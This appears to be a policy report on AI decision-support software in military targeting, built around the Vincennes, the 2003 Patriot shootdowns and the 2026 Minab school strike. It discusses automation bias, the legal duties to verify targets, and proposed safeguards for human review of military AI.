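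Better records are technically possible. People who work on Maven have told Manson that it could improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data and lets investigators trace a decision back to its sources. If the tags are preserved, the Pentagon could compare strikes in which a machine first detected the target with strikes in which a person did, in the same month and under the same rules.

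Recent changes have made outside checks harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also cut key civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database, while developing an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

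## Investigations of mistaken attacks

After a mistaken attack, military investigators can sometimes read system logs that outsiders lack, question the people who used the system and work out what each of them saw. They normally examine one event at a time, and only when the mistake was serious or public enough to need explaining.

The three cases below span almost forty years, and they went wrong in different ways.

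| | USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot batteries, 2003 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | An aircraft climbing | An incoming missile | A military building |
| What people believed | A fighter was diving at the ship | A missile was coming | The building was part of a naval base |
| What was there | An airliner | A British jet and, ten days later, an American one | A primary school |
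| Time to decide | Under four minutes | About a minute in the British case | A day or two, after years in which to correct the record |
| Check that failed | Comparing spoken reports with the screen | Electronic identification of friendly aircraft | Comparing the record with recent evidence |

### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. About seven minutes later the cruiser's crew, who thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking them, fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

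The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the tracks to the crew. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what people remembered. Shortly before the launch, the recordings showed the aircraft at about 12,000 feet and climbing, at a normal speed for an airliner. Several of the crew remembered it descending and accelerating towards them, and one had reported it at 7,800 feet.

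The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 because of a misread transponder, the radio that answers a radar signal with a code. The airliner was replying in a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. An operator reported a second code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, in a mode that only military aircraft use. The recordings contain no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty thought the operator had most likely left his equipment set to receive signals from the area around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on, and had picked up a military aircraft at the airport.

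Aegis could measure an aircraft's position and speed, but it couldn't tell what type it was. The track carried the label "unknown, assumed enemy", which was the usual procedure for aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas. The system held correct data that fitted an airliner, but the crew had to interpret them. The inquiry doesn't support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew ignored it.

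Fogarty concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The crew's mistake was almost the reverse of automation bias, since they trusted one another's reports over the system's correct data. The investigators thought that some of the crew unconsciously distorted later information to fit once they had heard "F-14". Boyd had warned about this kind of orientation failure in his briefings the year before.

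Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing a gun battle at the same time. The large display screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to remember the last number and compare it with the next. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting altitude on the large screens.

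People also had chances to correct the mistake. One crew member suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged him. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain judged it no threat. He reasoned partly that F-14s weren't known to be very effective against ships, so he would have held fire even if the aircraft had been an F-14.

The Navy was investigating its own officers and had reasons to be lenient. Crowe acknowledged only in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. But the finding that the airliner was climbing counts against the crew and is based on the ship's recordings, so it is probably the most reliable part of the inquiry.

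### Patriot crews and false missiles

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down both aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. Based on the jet's flight path, the software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew trusted this classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

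The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the British inquiry in 2004. The inquiry found that several safeguards had failed together. The software's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's identification equipment probably wasn't working, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for another identification mode that might have served as a backup. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to ask anyone else what the aircraft was.

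The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have felt very dangerous to people who believed a missile was heading for their radar.

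Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), commanders had by then ordered launchers to stay on standby to give people more control. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready so that the unit could respond if it had to. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The unit had misunderstood what the order to ready the launchers would do.

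The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It blamed the mistaken attacks on poor identification equipment, weak links between Patriot units and other air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles. Patriots engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or about 4,500 for each missile engaged.

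If every sortie passed within range of a Patriot and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. Crews who had trained against constant missile attacks would have little reason to expect such a high share of false alarms.

The Patriot crews needed to doubt their system more, while the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to trust theirs.

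### How a school stayed on the target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base that the United States attacked at the same time.

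Estimates of the number killed range from 156 to 168. The lowest is the final count by Minab's prosecutor, which consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the war's early weeks, gives at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which adds that there is still no final accounting. The later counts are lower, perhaps because officials had identified more of the bodies by then.

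The school building had been part of the base until a fence separated them between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, the watchtowers were also removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. All of these changes were visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had had an online presence for years.

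After the building changed, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's main database of foreign military sites, still listed it as part of the base in its target record. Officers at US Central Command reportedly took the strike coordinates from that record without checking it against newer evidence.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded the change in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the database that the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its report. Officials reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the record.

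Repeated review adds little if each reviewer starts from the same classification. A military lawyer might also have checked whether the base was a lawful target, but Just Security points out that a review based on the old classification couldn't have found the error in it.

The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The DIA is replacing it with a more automated one called MARS, but the work is years behind schedule, and GAO had flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. The Decoder also reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Outdated target data was therefore a fairly common problem, although its consequences at Minab were unusually terrible.

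Outdated images only partly explain the mistaken attack. According to the New York Times, the images used for the target were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence had gone up by 2016, so the images should already have shown the school's separate entrances and sports field. Newer images would have helped, but someone also had to examine the old ones closely and question the presence of a playground on a naval base.

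### Time to check

The school was a fixed building in a city, so nobody had to decide about it within a minute. If it was on a target list drawn up before the war, as former officers believe, Central Command could have checked it at any time in the previous decade. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for such targets. Analysts build the list over many years, lawyers examine it, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

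The number of targets may have mattered more than the deadline for any one of them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, repeats the official total of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. If ten reviewers were on duty at all hours for the 48 hours before, they could have given each of 1,000 targets about 29 minutes. That is enough time to compare an old satellite image with a new one and search the internet for the site's name. (Ten is an invented number, and the real one isn't public.)

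American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

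Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it. A commander remains responsible for verifying intelligence, but verification is much less likely to happen if hardly anyone knows how to do it.

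### The dispute over Maven

Critics blamed AI within days of the strike. The first detailed reply came less than three weeks after the strike, in Albergotti's article for Semafor on 18 March. His sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab would have been on a list made in advance. Officials quoted elsewhere also thought it unlikely that an AI system had introduced the error.

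Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for building a tool that looks for schools, but Central Command was already using Maven when the school was hit. His own account suggests one reason. Reviewers would send a target for comparison by computer vision, the software best able to spot a change, only if they had already noticed something odd about it.

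The official investigators seem to have been more critical of how people used the software. Bloomberg reported in September that they had found over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite images. A Russian summary of the story, Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026), lists the same three causes, and a Ukrainian summary, Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), names the software as Maven. According to Bloomberg, some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated records. Palantir answered that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data.

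The Semafor and Bloomberg reports contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Semafor's sources mainly explained how a school got onto the list, while Bloomberg's mainly explained why nobody removed it. An old record made by people could have caused the error, and misplaced confidence in Maven could have kept people from catching it. Just Security had raised this possibility before the investigators reported, warning that software might give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

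If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was fine. This was an error of omission, like the missed events in Skitka's cockpit experiments. But the students in those experiments trusted an aid that did announce most events, while the staff relied on a warning function that may not have existed. If Maven had no way of detecting outdated records, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the record was current. The staff needed to know what Maven did and didn't check, and better training in judging its accuracy would not have addressed that.

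Palantir's defence is fair but incomplete. The DIA kept the record, Central Command used it, and a company can't be expected to know the history of every building in Iran. But the design of the display affects how easily people notice that a record is old. Showing a "last verified" date beside each target, or not proposing targets that nobody had verified for five years, would not require Palantir to correct any data. The company has also said that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, and it is hard to claim credit for that while treating the age of the target data as someone else's responsibility.

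It remains unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map, so people can make this kind of mistake without AI. A smaller staff working by hand might have struck fewer targets on the first day and checked each one more carefully, or it might have accepted the old record without checking it. To judge which is more likely, investigators would need to know how Central Command checked fixed targets before it had Maven and how often it found errors.

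Some accounts give AI a larger role than the evidence supports. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. About that many targets were struck that day, but many of them probably came from older lists. A program can rank or retrieve an old target without having chosen it. The investigators haven't said publicly which program, if any, showed the school to an officer as a target.

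### What the inquiries have found

American investigators worked out early that an American missile had hit the school. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. These stages cover whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. In July leaders still hadn't ordered the next standard stage, a review of the intelligence. An official told CNN that Central Command had blocked others from looking into the strike.

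The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that a separate investigation began in March and that its staff interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. In May, Admiral Cooper, the commander of Central Command, called the inquiry complex and promised to publish its findings when it was finished. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

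In March, President Trump blamed the attack on Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By June, he was saying that mistakes happen in war and that nobody had done it on purpose.

As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon had not published the inquiry by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported in October that it had been nearly finished for months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News, which is openly hostile to the administration, summarised that story under a headline accusing Hegseth of burying the report. The finding of over-reliance on AI comes from leaks, and without the report outsiders can't see what evidence the investigators had for it or how much weight they gave it.

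The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its own findings in September. It interviewed 73 people for a report that also covered other events, and it examined satellite images, video and weapon fragments. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission identified seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had gone after the first. (Just Security's earlier account has three impacts, with the second hitting a prayer room where the principal had sent the pupils.)

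The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, not at the base next door. This fits well with an outdated record, which could direct an accurate missile to the wrong building. A more accurate weapon would therefore not have saved anyone.

The mission's judgement of what American officers were thinking is more open to argument. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It considered the failure to update and verify the intelligence worse than negligence, because American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting something civilian and acted recklessly. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story, adds that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

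If that is right, the old database record wasn't the only failure. Checking that a commander is present requires more recent information than checking what a building is used for, because he may leave within minutes while the building's use may stay the same for years. The mission had little opportunity to examine how either check was carried out. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

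The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, calling the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, biased, but they didn't answer the specific points about the school. The same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes, which makes the accusation of bias harder to believe. The report isn't legally binding. The rules on precautions govern what an attacker must verify, but the mission and the leaked American findings largely agree on the physical facts.

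### Staff cuts and new procedures

The Pentagon had been cutting staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Soon after the war began, The Wall Street Journal reported that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, in which he notes that the strike came after Hegseth had moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements.

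The cuts may well have raised the risk of a mistake, since someone assigned to look for schools near a base is more likely to find one. But the record had been wrong since at least 2016, and the analyst's note went astray in 2019, years before the cuts. No public evidence shows that anyone who lost their job would have checked this building.

Central Command has changed its procedures since the strike. The changes should be judged by whether they would have caught this error, and some obvious reforms would not have. A second signature adds little if both officers read the same record. A newer satellite image helps only if someone compares it with the old one, and a rule that targets must be "verified" could still let staff rely on the earlier reviews. A compulsory check by someone who starts from recent images, without seeing the target's old label, would have been much more likely to catch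 the error.

Linking the databases would also have helped, because the analyst's observation already existed. But the software would still have had to match the 2019 note to the right building and show it to someone before the strike, and that person would have had to decide which of the two records to believe. When a newer note contradicts an old classification, the target should not go forward until somebody has determined which is right.

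Some targeting experts want software to check targets against public sources such as Google Maps. Suppose it checked 1,000 targets and flagged 50 where the map showed a school, clinic or shop. If each flagged target took an analyst an hour to review, ten analysts could finish in five hours. The check would miss places that aren't on any map, and an enemy could add false schools to protect real bases, but it would probably have flagged Shajareh Tayyebeh.

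After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder sees as a move toward more automation. More automation could reduce errors like this one, but it could also repeat them if staff again assume that the new software checks something it doesn't. Whoever installs the software should tell staff exactly which records it compares, how recent those records are, and what it means when no warning appears.

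### From one accident to an error rate

A good accident investigation can show how a failure happened in more detail than an experiment can. Before Minab, a researcher might have guessed that staff would take a lack of warnings as reassurance, and the leaked findings suggest that some did under real conditions. Engineers can now put an outdated record into an exercise and see whether anyone notices.

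An investigation of one mistaken attack can't show how often similar mistakes happen. Military authorities investigate strikes that kill many people, but a missile that hits an empty warehouse by mistake may never be noticed. They also don't usually investigate cases in which a reviewer caught the error before the attack, for example by spotting a playground and removing the building from the target list.

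This also makes causes hard to judge. If staff skip the image comparison for 90% of targets, investigators who pick a strike at random will find a skipped comparison nine times out of ten. Finding one in a disastrous strike therefore doesn't show how much skipping raises the risk. Measuring that would require counting the bad records that get through with the comparison and without it. The Minab case is unusually clear because anyone who had compared the images carefully would have seen a school.

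Patriot is one of the few cases where an error rate can be calculated, and the rate depends on the denominator. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine enemy missiles, so about 18% of those 11 engagements were mistakes. A battery commander deciding whether to believe an alarm needs a figure like this. A pilot deciding whether to fly needs the rate per flight, which was two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500.

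Central Command could estimate the share of its target records that are wrong without waiting for another accident. Analysts could compare 300 randomly chosen records with recent images and public maps. If they found no errors, the true share of bad records could still plausibly be as high as 1%, equivalent to 130 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran.

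## Rules and safeguards for human judgement

The officers who attacked the school in Minab had a legal duty to check what they were attacking, and using software did not reduce that duty. But the law of war does not specify how much checking is enough, and most of the newer rules on military AI cover weapons rather than the programs that advise people on using them.

### The duty to verify

The main legal text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duty to take feasible precautions.

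"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's crew with a missile approaching can do very little, but a staff planning to bomb a building next week can order new images, ask another agency and look the place up online.

Software can make more checks feasible. If a program can compare a thousand targets with public maps overnight, a staff that has the program but doesn't run it will struggle to argue that it did everything feasible. But software can also make careful checking harder if a staff uses it to lengthen the target list from 50 a day to 500. Haste ought to be a weaker excuse in that case, because the staff chose to create the time pressure.

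The protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school, a house or another normally civilian place is not serving a military purpose. This rule protects people only when somebody has a doubt. The record for Minab listed the school as part of a naval base, so officers who relied on it may never have doubted that it was a military target. A display can remove doubt in the same way if it shows an uncertain match as a red icon with no sign of the uncertainty.

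The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, commissioned the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In it, the ICRC accepts that decision support systems can help commanders weigh all the available information, but insists that people must still make the legal judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. It adds that relying on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy the law. By that standard, an officer who approves building 31 as a target because of its icon alone has probably not done enough, even if the icon is right.

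### The reasonable commander

Tribunals judge a commander on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available at the time. The idea goes back to the 1948 judgment on Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him much further than they did. The judges acquitted him on that charge because they considered the situation as it had appeared to him. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the reasonable person as someone who makes reasonable use of the information available.

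AI makes it hard to say what information an officer has. An old map that marks building 31 as a clinic may be in the system, three clicks away from someone with 200 targets to get through. It is also hard to say when it is reasonable to believe the software. Trusting its fifty-first recommendation seems reasonable if the last fifty were right, but often nobody has checked whether they were. No international court seems to have ruled on a commander's reliance on AI advice, so lawyers have to argue from cases about informants and human analysts.

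### Rules written for weapons

Article 36 of the same protocol obliges a state that develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. A new missile plainly needs a review, but whether Maven needs one is debatable. A program that picks out buildings and ranks ways to strike them may have more influence over who dies than many weapons do, and "method of warfare" is a broad phrase. But if an army had to review everything that informs an attack, it would have to review its maps and radios too. One workable rule would be to review any software whose output people use to choose targets.

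Even then, the review could miss most of the danger. Lawyers ask whether the normal use of a weapon would be illegal, and a program that suggests targets is not illegal in itself. The risk lies in how a busy staff uses it, so a useful review would have to cover the staff's procedures too. The software also changes too often for a full legal review of every update. The 18th Airborne Corps reported 62 updates in ten months, or roughly one every five days. Reviewers would have to pick out the updates that matter, such as a new detection model.

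The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive covers a munition that finds targets and shows them to its operator, but on the usual reading it does not cover a headquarters platform that shows an operator a thousand buildings, because the platform isn't a weapon.

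CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring Maven under the directive's testing and approval rules. The proposal is also meant to get such software into wider use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for the smaller step of tightening existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

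On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. No new version seems to have become public by early December.

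The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states endorsed, covers military AI in general, including advisory software. Its signatories promise, among other things, to train personnel against automation bias, to keep methods and data sources auditable, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states.

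### The UN talks

The longest-running international talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, are also about weapons. The treaty has 128 member states, which decide by consensus. ThePrint reported that the draft text proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty on those terms would not cover Maven, because a person is involved between the selection of a target and its engagement.

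A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Under the compromise described in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), government experts will draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The Swiss presidency called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

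A second set of talks does cover decision support. In late 2024 the UN General Assembly widened the subject to military AI beyond weapon systems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this change a landmark. States held three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, and Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to every state. Many favoured an open-ended working group, and several wanted it to focus on specific topics, such as how to design responsible systems. China supported a new process. Russia, which had voted against the exchanges, attended and said that any dialogue must work by consensus, which would give it a veto. The United States also voted against the exchanges and did not attend, having called UN decisions on the future of AI a gross violation of national sovereignty.

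The American position isn't entirely consistent. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI and security the same week, and its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had helped to fund it. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre is writing voluntary guidelines for companies.

### A Senate bill and a contract dispute

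The most specific proposals are in the United States Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the section would require the systems it covers to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each selection of a target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

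This was still a committee draft in July, and the full Senate and the House could change it. Its effect on a headquarters would depend on whether "military AI" in the final text includes programs that only recommend. The duty to record the data and logic behind a target would be more useful there than the duty to provide a stop button, because users of such programs can already reject a recommendation by not acting on it.

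Some limits on military AI have come from its suppliers. Anthropic, whose Claude model was the first to work inside Maven on classified networks, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to recount what followed. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

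Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk covered by the procurement law. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

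Both sides had an understandable case. A military does not want a supplier to be able to rule out a lawful operation, especially once its staff depend on the product. A supplier may answer that "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and there is little law on military AI. The dispute changed little for decision support, however, because neither of Anthropic's bans would have stopped Claude from helping to suggest a target that a person then approved. Contract terms are also a fragile safeguard, because a customer as large as the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

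### Is a human approver enough?

The ICRC worries that a person can be present and still have no real say. When one program merges several steps that used to involve people, the user can only judge whether to trust the program. The ICRC therefore wants users to have time to deliberate and to be able to understand an output, challenge it and check it against another source. It notes that the US Army, in a 2016 handbook, already recognised slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

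Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, explain why even a sceptical officer may approve a recommendation despite having the formal power to reject it. An officer who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame personally, but one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. They also cite an Israeli source who said that officers felt judged by how many targets they generated, which gives them another reason to approve.

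They also question whether faster nuclear warning would give leaders more time to think. If software detects a launch three minutes sooner but officers need five minutes to rule out a software error, leaders have two minutes less to decide. The concern is fair, but officers also have to check alarms from older radars, so only the checking time that AI adds should be subtracted from the time it saves.

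Amoroso and colleagues' legal conclusion about Gaza is less secure. They argue that a known error rate of about 10% in Israel's Lavender system made unlawful attacks a virtual certainty. The figure comes from anonymous officers, whose account is disputed, and it applied to the list of names before any later checks. If the officers' description of those checks is accurate, the case is strong, because spending 20 seconds checking a target who is asleep at home is not doing everything feasible.

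Militaries and some analysts argue that AI can improve precautions by searching more information than a staff could, and that people also die while a commander waits. A rough calculation shows when a further check does more harm than good. Suppose an enemy gun kills two people an hour in a nearby town, and checking its position again takes 30 minutes. If the position is correct, one more person dies on average during the check. Suppose also that 10% of such positions are wrong, that a strike on a wrong one would kill 15 people, and that the check catches 80% of the mistakes. The check then prevents 1.2 deaths per proposed strike (10% × 80% × 15), while the delay allows 0.9. If only 5% of positions are wrong, the check prevents 0.6 deaths and the delay allows 0.95, so the commander would do better to fire. The law doesn't reduce to this sum, but the calculation shows that requiring the same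 amount of review for every target would be a mistake. Leaving a building alone for a day usually does little harm if no one is firing from it, and at Minab there had been years to check.

People who think human approval is too weak a safeguard draw opposite conclusions. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the Army War College, expect armed forces to stop requiring human approval for each use of force in intense fighting. Amoroso and colleagues want to strengthen human approval through better design, clearly divided responsibility and training, preferably under a treaty and otherwise through national manuals. Their proposals are easier to test than Hill and Gerras's prediction, provided that someone turns them into procedures an auditor can inspect.

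### Records and the people who own them

The Minab strike and the earlier calculation about copied reports are the reasons to require a date and source on each record. Sensors can add dates automatically, so most of the extra work falls on people who type reports. If that work took 30 seconds per report, 1,000 typed reports a day would take about eight hours of staff time across the whole force.

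An auditor could pick 50 targets from the display at random and ask the staff to trace each one back to an original observation. The auditor would record how many targets can't be traced, how long the others take, and whether the date on the screen is the date of the observation or of the last copy. Maven reportedly tags all its data, so this should be easy to try.

Records also need a named owner with the duty and authority to correct or suspend an entry. The evidence for this is mostly one case, the Minab record that nobody corrected. An owner might have fixed it, but might also have missed the error.

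The reviews would take less staff time than one might expect. Reviewing 13,000 records once a year, about the number of targets struck in Iran, would take 4,300 hours at 20 minutes each, or the full-time work of two to three analysts. Auditors could submit corrections through the ordinary channels and measure how many days each takes to reach the target database. They should also check that the owner can actually block a target, because an owner without that power could be blamed for a mistaken strike without having been able to prevent it.

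### Limits, planted errors and second checks

A limit on target approvals would stop a commander from using all the time that software saves to approve more targets. The earlier calculation of review time shows why volume matters, but nobody has measured how much less often trained reviewers catch errors when they work faster, so any specific limit is a guess.

Four approvals an hour is a reasonable limit to examine. After the first day, American forces in Iran struck about 324 targets a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 81 hours of review, or ten people working eight-hour shifts. If they rejected half the targets they reviewed, the force would need twenty. The thousand or so targets of the first day would have taken the same ten people about three days, and many of those targets had probably been on lists for much longer. Careful review was therefore feasible at the pace of a very large air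 campaign, unless the software was proposing many times more targets than the force struck. Urgent targets, such as the gun shelling the town, would need an exception, and auditors should count how often staffs use it.

System logs can show how long each approval took, but a reviewer can leave a window open without examining what is in it. Auditors should also check whether the reviewer opened the source image.

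Supervisors can measure attention more directly by slipping false targets into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport software similarly adds pictures of guns to X-ray images of real luggage. If a staff receives 1,000 proposals a day and 20 are planted, reviewing those 20 takes 2% of its time. One day is too short to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 of 200 over ten days, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%.

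A planted target must never reach anyone who can fire, so the system has to withdraw it as soon as the reviewer responds. Many commanders would allow this only in exercises. The test also measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Staff who reliably spot wooden decoys may still approve a school as a target because its record is outdated, so some planted targets should contain that kind of error.

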